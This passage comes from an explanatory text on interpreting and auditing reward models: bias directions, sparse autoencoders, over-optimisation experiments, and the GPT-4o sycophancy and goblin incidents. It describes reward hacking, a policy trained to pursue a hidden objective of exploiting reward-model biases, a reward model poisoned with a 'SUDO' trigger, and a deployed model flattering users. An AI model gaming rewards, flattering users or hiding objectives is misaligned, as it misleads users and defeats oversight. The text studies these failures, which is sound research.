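1. Collect verbose and concise answers to the same questions.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the hidden states.
3. Subtract the average for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.

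The product p · h then measures how verbose a new answer looks to the probe. To find out whether the score uses this direction, the researcher removes it and passes what is left through the same head:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The score falls by (p · h)(w · p). Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, p is (1, 0), w is (0.5, 1) and b is 0:

| | Hidden state | Score | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
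| Verbose answer | (3, 1.2) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Concise answer | (1, 1.6) | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The model preferred the verbose answer only because of the length direction. If the head's first weight were 0 instead of 0.5, the probe would detect length just as well, but removing the direction would not change the score. A probe therefore shows that the model has some information, but showing that the score depends on it requires an intervention such as removing the direction.

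### What removing a direction changed

*One Bias After Another* applies this method to five reward models. Three come from the Skywork V2 series, one comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on a small network called DeBERTa.

The researchers used school maths problems to study the effect of length. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length would prefer the correct solution equally often, whether that solution was the original or the longer version.

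| Reward model | Chose correct, concise | Chose correct, verbose | Chose correct, verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's accuracy is 83.7% when the correct solutions are long, which could be mistaken for competence if no other cases were tested. With the length direction removed, it does no better than guessing, so its accuracy depended on length rather than the maths. The four newer models instead penalise long solutions. Removing the direction restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy in three of them, but the improvement in Skywork-Llama was small enough to be chance.

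All five models also penalised hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer, the rate at which the models preferred it to a plain incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 points. Removing a direction for hedging almost eliminated this penalty.

The removal also showed that Skywork-Llama had information about which exam questions it could answer, but its preference for confidence had masked this information. Before the removal, the model preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. After the removal, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%.

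Removing the directions for length, hedging and position (a bias described below) together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

However, a direction built from maths solutions may not represent the same thing in other kinds of responses. The AllenAI model had penalised long maths solutions, but on RewardBench 2 its scores rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Removing the direction raised the correlation to 0.44. The researchers see this as the intended correction of a penalty on long responses. They may be right, but the correlation can't show whether the new scores match quality more closely, because longer responses on that benchmark could be better or worse on average.

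### Where a single direction was not enough

The researchers report two biases that they say nobody had described in reward models before. One is a preference for answers in certain positions in a list of options. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after the intervention. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

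The other is a sensitivity to the styles of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. None of the five has Qwen2.5-7B as its base model, so this can't be a preference for their own base model's writing. The researchers conclude that style contaminates the rewards. But responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also tend to be better, and a correlation can't distinguish the two explanations.

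Sycophancy resisted the intervention most clearly. The researchers added a line such as "I think the answer is 12" to questions that a reward model had got right. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models switched to it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers then built a direction for agreement with the user and removed it.

On a varied set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B afterwards accepted wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, to 16.8% from 57.0%. The AllenAI model got worse in both respects on maths. It accepted wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct ones 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

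A user's opinion is often good evidence, so a model that ignores it loses useful information. To remove only the harmful part of the opinion's influence, the researchers would need a direction that separates agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with one who is right. They trained classifiers to find one, and these scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent classifiers for length scored above 0.99 in all four newer models.

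The researchers therefore call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases, and sycophancy and style high-complexity ones. This division is not clean. The length classifier only had to separate long answers from short ones, whereas the sycophancy classifier had to separate good agreement from bad, which depends on what the correct answer is. The style classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.85, overlapping with some of the results for position and hedging. The practical finding is better supported. One direction can carry both a bias and useful information, so removing it removes both.

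### Sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, a researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which appeared earlier as a way of finding features in preference data, can also break up a reward model's own hidden states without a list of suspects. It first converts a hidden state h into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

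‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z, called features, at zero. A researcher usually names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. To test the feature's effect, the researcher reduces its contribution to ĥ, runs the later layers on the altered state, and measures how the score changes.

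*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this method to study preferences that flip when someone changes the wording. The team trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on a middle layer of four reward models. They then edited pairs that the models had ranked correctly, in three ways:

- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o reworded the parts of both responses that affected the score most, repeating this up to 15 times until the preference flipped.
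- **Added notes:** the better response got a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one got a note calling it helpful and safe.
- **Trigger word:** the prompt got the word "SUDO". The team used this only on a reward model whose developers had deliberately poisoned 10% of its training examples.

On pairs about harmlessness, paraphrases flipped 41% of Skywork-Llama's correct preferences and added notes flipped 36%. The "SUDO" edit flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences. The team describes all three edits as preserving meaning, which is doubtful for the notes, since a reader might reasonably mark down a response that ends by warning that it may be misleading.

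The team next trained a classifier to tell edited pairs from originals, using the features. They also tried to reverse the flips by suppressing the 200 features whose activity had risen most after the edits. As a control, they suppressed 200 features chosen at random. These are the results for the poisoned model on the harmlessness pairs:

| Edit | Classifier accuracy | Flips reversed, selected features | Flips reversed, random features |
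|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 92.7% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Added notes | 98.2% | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Trigger word | 92.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% |

The classifier detected all three edits, but only the trigger-word result gives strong evidence that the selected features caused the flips. For paraphrases, suppressing the selected features worked no better than suppressing random ones, so the features that best distinguish paraphrased text may not be the ones that changed the score.

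The classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewording. It compared original pairs with edited pairs whose preferences had flipped, and its data included no edited pairs whose preferences had stayed the same. When the team tested the Skywork-Llama classifier on paraphrases by Claude instead of GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. That is well above chance, so some of what it learned carried over.

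The same type of classifier reached only 51.4% on paraphrases when it used the poisoned model's hidden states directly. The team attributes the difference to how the autoencoder separates features. The order of averaging may also contribute. The autoencoder processes every token before the team averages over the response, while the direct method averages the hidden states first and loses detail. Testing an untrained network of the same size, applied token by token, would show how much this order matters.

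The team's other repair adds a learned correction to the score, calculated from all the features. In Skywork-Llama it reversed 81.3% of the flips caused by notes and 20.5% of those caused by paraphrases. With notes it had not been trained on, it reversed 68.7%. The correction may be useful, but it explains little. It is in effect a small second reward model trained to rank edited pairs correctly, which it can do without identifying why the original ranking changed.

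### Reading a model through its scores

Researchers can also learn a lot about a reward model without looking inside it. One method is to have the model score every token in its vocabulary, each a word or part of a word, as a complete answer to the same question. Ranking the scores shows which tokens score highest and lowest, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which features affect the score.

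When researchers did this with ten open reward models, using questions about values, they found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. The models overvalued common tokens. Their scores also depended heavily on how the question was framed, in ways that resemble human cognitive biases. Some models showed worrying biases about identity groups, possibly as an unintended result of training them to be harmless.

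This search covers every single-token answer, but it can't be extended to much longer ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion two-token answers, and users mostly want paragraphs. A preference for common words may also fade once the words are part of a sentence. The method is best for finding oddities that researchers can then investigate with other methods.

### Grading explanations in words

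*RewardExplainer*, described earlier as a way of searching for biases, trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores in writing, which most people would rather read than a table of features. The explainer is given two scored responses and suggests behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as "organises the answer into steps". Another language model then adds a suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations of that kind.

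The researchers graded the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. GPT-5-mini made the edits for the test, and the reward model scored them. GPT-5-mini also rated how well the explanations described the differences between the responses, without seeing the scores. Finally, it had to say which response fitted each explanation better, and got credit for choosing the one that the reward model preferred. Here are the results for one reward model, FsfairX, with a small explainer before and after it learned from the edits:

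| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini picked the preferred response | 73.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5-mini's quality rating (out of 2) | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| Adding the behaviour raised the score | 45.0% | 65.3% |
| Removing it lowered the score | 42.5% | 58.6% |
| Both edits worked | 32.3% | 48.4% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but the gap between 91.6% and 48.4% is a reason to distrust explanations that merely sound right. An explanation can accurately describe how the preferred response differs from the other one without identifying what raised its score. For example, if only the accurate answer in each pair has bullet points, "uses bullet points" will always identify the preferred answer, even if the reward model responds only to accuracy.

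The edits can mislead too. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the suggested behaviour was answering directly before giving context. The low-scoring response was muddled and mentioned cattle having wings. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the response more direct but also added a clear, correct answer, so either change could explain the rise.

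Another example is more convincing. The task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the answer is v = −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to a response that worked step by step to v = 24, and 2.4 to one that just said v = 4. Adding steps to the shorter response raised its score, and removing steps from the longer one lowered its score. Both answers are wrong, so the model can't have preferred the longer response for being correct, and the edits suggest it was responding to the steps.

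### An audit with a planted answer

Methods like these are hard to judge when nobody knows what they ought to find. One solution is to plant an objective for them to find, as Anthropic did in 2025, though in a policy rather than a reward model. Its researchers used invented documents to teach a language model that reward models have 52 particular biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others, including ones that its training had never rewarded. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

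Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, carefully chosen prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send prompts, and did not find it.

This shows that a blind audit can succeed, but not how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the biases. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so its failure might also have been due to bad luck or less skill.

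Auditing a reward model would be different because it returns only a number. Auditors can ask a policy questions and look for slips in its answers. This policy was also trained on descriptions of the biases it exploited, which left traces that auditors could search for using words. A reward model's preferences may instead come from thousands of labels, without any document stating them. But auditors can score as many responses as they like, and they have a single output to trace back through the network.

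The closest equivalent would be to plant a bias in a reward model and give the model to auditors who don't know what to look for. In the "SUDO" experiment, however, the team already knew the trigger and selected the features by comparing prompts with and without it. The team showed that a researcher can find and suppress a known trigger's effects inside the model, which is easier than discovering an unknown trigger.

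### From a feature for accuracy to an accurate score

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that becomes active when an answer gives the correct year for the Peace of Westphalia or many other events, and names it "historical accuracy". The reward model's scores might still not follow historical accuracy, for several reasons.

A feature that represents accuracy might barely affect the score. If a correct date raises the feature's activity by 2 units and each unit adds 0.1 points, getting the date right is worth 0.2 points. If padding adds 0.6 points through other features, a padded answer with the wrong date will still score 0.4 points higher than an unpadded answer with the right one.

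The name might also be wrong, because it is based on the texts the researcher read, perhaps a few dozen. If they all came from well-edited reference works, the feature could be responding to an encyclopaedic tone, which goes with correct dates in those texts. It would then be just as active when a language model invents a date in the same tone. This is the same problem as with length and quality, except that now the researcher can't tell two explanations apart.

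If an intervention removes a direction and the score doesn't change, the same information may still reach the score by another route. After *One Bias After Another* removed one length direction from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a new classifier could still separate long answers from short ones (0.77, where guessing gives 0.5). A change in the score can also mislead. Suppressing random features reversed about a third of the flips caused by paraphrasing, so disrupting the hidden state can be enough to change scores.

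Having a language model check the explanation doesn't solve this. If that model also rates bulleted answers as clearer, it may approve "the reward model favours clarity" as an explanation of a preference for bullet points.

A defender of interpretability can fairly reply that after naming a feature, researchers should use it to predict how the model will treat new inputs, then test those predictions. For the accuracy feature, changing 1648 to 1658 should lower both its activity and the score. If the researcher suppresses the feature, the same change should affect the score much less. Rewriting the answer in a chatty tone should leave the feature active as long as the date is right. If these predictions also hold for scientific dates and for texts in other languages, an encyclopaedic tone is no longer a plausible explanation.

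The hedging direction passed a modest test of this kind. The researchers had built it from short answers with one fixed opening phrase. They then looked at 257 pairs of ordinary responses from RewardBench 2 where removing the direction had changed a model's preference. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. So the direction had captured something more general than one phrase, although the difference is small and the judge was another language model.

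If the predictions about the accuracy feature held up too, researchers could use them to answer part of the argument from training history, just as they can use edited pairs. The test can't replace an independent standard, because the researcher still needs to know which dates are correct to make it. But it can give people a reason to expect that a reward model that passed on the dates they checked will also do well on dates they haven't.

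## What happens when outputs are optimised against the score

Testers usually build a held-out test from responses that nobody chose for their scores, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use the score to decide which responses people see. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so optimising against the score favours overrated responses as well as good ones. A reward model can therefore rank ordinary responses well and still misjudge the ones that optimisation selects, which makes optimisation a severe test of its preferences.

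### How selection picks out errors

Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This reward model is right about 75% of random pairs, and its average error is zero. With best-of-n sampling, the expected values for the winning response are:

| n | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Winner's expected error |
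|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

When the highest-scoring of n responses is selected, its expected error grows with n, even though the average error over all responses stays at zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule that normally distributed quality and error contribute to the selected response's score in proportion to their variances. If quality had a standard deviation of 1 and error had a standard deviation of 2, error would account for four fifths of the score.

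In this example, selection makes the score exaggerate the improvement, but the responses still get better as n grows. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern. Suppose one response in 1,000 has invented sources and a quality of −3, and the reward model scores it above every ordinary response:

| n | Chance that the winner has invented sources | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
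| 4 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.18 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | −3.00 |

Quality now peaks at an n of about 60 and then collapses. Pushing the score up past such a peak is called over-optimisation. The fault lowers accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 points, so a held-out test would probably miss it, much as a low average error can hide a bad policy. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is better than a random response only about 36% of the time. The p and q that a tester estimates from ordinary pairs don't apply to the highest-scoring responses.

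Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Whether or Where?* which kinds of error cause a decline. When n is 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of the policy's responses by score, so the result depends on the quality of that small group. They assumed that quality has a maximum and that errors don't depend on quality. With normally distributed errors, the winner's quality keeps rising as n grows. If large errors are somewhat more common, it levels off. If they are much more common, it eventually falls back to the average, because a very high score then reflects the error more than the quality.

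Quality can also decline when errors are normally distributed, if the reward model makes its largest errors on the worst responses. In one such simulation, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the highest-scoring response still declined.

### The first experiments

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

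Optimising against ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap with a reference summary, produced the same pattern, except that quality peaked sooner and lower. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a policy trained only by imitation. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. So a metric's accuracy can depend on which policy wrote the responses.

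Measuring the whole curve takes many human judgments, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. As optimisation increased, the policy's score from the standard model first rose and then fell.

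For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the standard's score closely followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The numbers α and β, which depend on the reward model, set the initial rise and the later decline. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or at an n of about 1,400. The team settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed

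gain = d × (α − β × log d)

which also rises to a peak and then falls.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more data could be optimised against further before the outputs got worse. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't produce better outputs at a given distance from that policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

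Most of the decline has been attributed to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

The labels in this experiment matched the standard on every pair, so haste or bias among labellers can't explain the decline. A reward model can therefore fail under optimisation even if its labels matched quality perfectly. But the standard was itself a reward model trained on human judgements. If it shared a mistake with the smaller models, a policy that exploited the mistake would have appeared to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the standard and what people want.

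### Results with current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this design with newer models. The standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The team varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The largest gain in the standard's score, at the best n for each reward model, followed

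peak gain = a + b × √(log M)

This growth is very slow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 adds 0.41b, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 takes 30 times as many extra labels and adds only 0.34b. The exact formula is less certain, since one using log M instead of its square root fitted nearly as well. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, and the smallest dataset covered only two, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. Still, more data seems to raise the peak without removing the need to stop optimising.

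Developers now mostly train on checkable answers in maths and programming. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied two tasks without such answers, counselling and story writing. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each task and used separate benchmarks to estimate quality. The reward model's score kept rising, while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell:

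| Task | Benchmark score at its peak | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Story writing | 58.9 | 54.8 |

By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, so using experts did not prevent over-optimisation.

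These habits show that a policy can get worse even if each preference behind it is reasonable. Starting one reply with "Okay" does no harm, and a reader comparing two replies might fairly prefer the one that starts that way. But someone who reads a hundred such replies will find them mechanical. Preference pairs can't show this fault because no single response contains it.

Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by having another language model look for habits every five steps and write penalties for them. With the penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5, both higher than the peaks without them. This suggests that the habits, or faults that went with them, caused part of the decline. But the penalties also added that model's judgement to the reward, which may explain some of the improvement. Retraining the reward model on these habits did not stop the policy from exploiting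 it.

Similar failures have occurred in other settings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, so the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that optimising against its helpfulness reward model could reduce performance on complex reasoning.

Replacing the reward model with a written list of criteria doesn't remove the problem either. In a medical experiment reported in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score used for training rose to 72%, while the score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600.

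### The GPT-4o update

Over-optimisation in an experiment usually wastes only computing time, but in April 2025 a related failure affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

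The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

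Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different users, seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results.

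OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

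The A/B test was a weak check because it used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of data that had just been added to the training. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, and only they reported a problem.

The thumbs-up reward's contribution is harder to determine. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says the changes may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without the new reward, which would isolate that reward's effect.

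*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained three models, giving zero, moderate or high weight to a reward model that predicted users' "Love" reactions. They randomly assigned users of a live product to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each. The more weight the reward had, the more Love reactions the model received. But the model with the highest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The researchers found this by reading responses, because the number of Love reactions had only increased.

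### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published a year after the GPT-4o update, explains why the company's models had started using too many metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions rose even more with GPT-5.4.

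A second investigation found that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This didn't yet show that a reward was responsible, because the request for playful language in the Nerdy system prompt could have encouraged the metaphors.

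OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. It also describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more of the policy's responses, then grows stronger if developers use those responses as examples in later training. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most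 mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

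The explanation from this investigation is better supported than the one in the GPT-4o account, because OpenAI compared scores on responses to the same tasks and tracked how the habit developed during training. But responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and that may have raised their scores. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful metaphor and scoring the response again would separate the two explanations. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this also removed the prompt, so the drop doesn't show how much the reward mattered. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward.

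*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes smaller, controlled fine-tuning experiments that can test how the habit spreads. They include a "Goblin" condition, tested under several system prompts. One prompt begins like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and another forbids mentioning goblins unless they are clearly relevant.

Even if OpenAI is right that the preference came from the Nerdy reward, that doesn't show the preference was wrong for the Nerdy personality. Someone who chose a playful personality may have enjoyed an occasional goblin metaphor. The metaphors became a problem when they grew too frequent and spread to people who hadn't asked for them.

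Both accounts come from the company that trained the models, and neither includes the data outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. Both faults were also easy to notice, because users recognise flattery and anyone can search for the word "goblin". If a reward slightly favoured confident answers to medical questions, the effect might spread in the same way with no particular word to search for. We therefore can't infer from these two cases how often rewards have unwanted effects, or how often developers find them.

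### Is light filtering still safe?

A defender of reward models can accept all of this and still use one to choose the best of a few responses. Failure under strong optimisation needn't discredit that use, just as a bathroom scale that jams above 150 kilograms can still weigh a child. But the filtering must be light enough to stay within the range where the scores are reliable.

A limit on best-of-n sampling supports this defence. If a policy gives some type of response a fraction f of the time, the chance that at least one of n responses is of that type is at most n × f. Selecting the best of 16 can therefore raise the rate of invented sources from 0.1% to no more than 1.6%, however much the reward model overrates them. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could raise the rate to 100%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the related point that best-of-n sampling stays close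 to the original policy unless n grows exponentially.

There is also evidence that light filtering usually works. Human judges preferred the lightly optimised summaries in the 2020 experiment, and benchmark accuracy predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling well. Gui and colleagues studied 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average response. In a separate test of four reward models on maths problems, they found no statistically clear decline with up to 256 answers per problem, as long as each reward model received the question in the normal format.

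The six exceptions were all in programming, and some failed at very small values of n. With the Eurus reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by n = 32. With three other reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than choosing one at random. The n × f limit does not protect against this, because it rules out very little when bad responses are already common.

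Developers can check for this before filtering. Gui and colleagues used correctness labels on half of the data to choose a maximum n for the combinations that looked risky, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using an n of 32, this improved correctness by 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points on average across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a lower limit would help about as well as their new measure did, so developers can also use held-out tests to spot likely problems.

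The result of such a check holds only for the conditions tested. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the maths answers without the questions and in a different format, the best n fell from 64 to 4. A test with 32 responses also can't show what would happen with 1,000, because a fault in the top thousandth of scores will rarely appear among 32.

Light filtering can also become heavy if developers repeat it. Suppose they select the best of 16 responses, train the policy to imitate the winners, and repeat this twice. If the reward model always prefers responses with invented sources and the policy imitates perfectly, the share of such responses rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, then to 23%, and then to 98%. Three rounds of choosing from 16 have the same effect as choosing once from 4,096. Developers who filter repeatedly therefore need to check the latest policy's outputs against an independent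 standard, even if the reward model passed its test before the first round.
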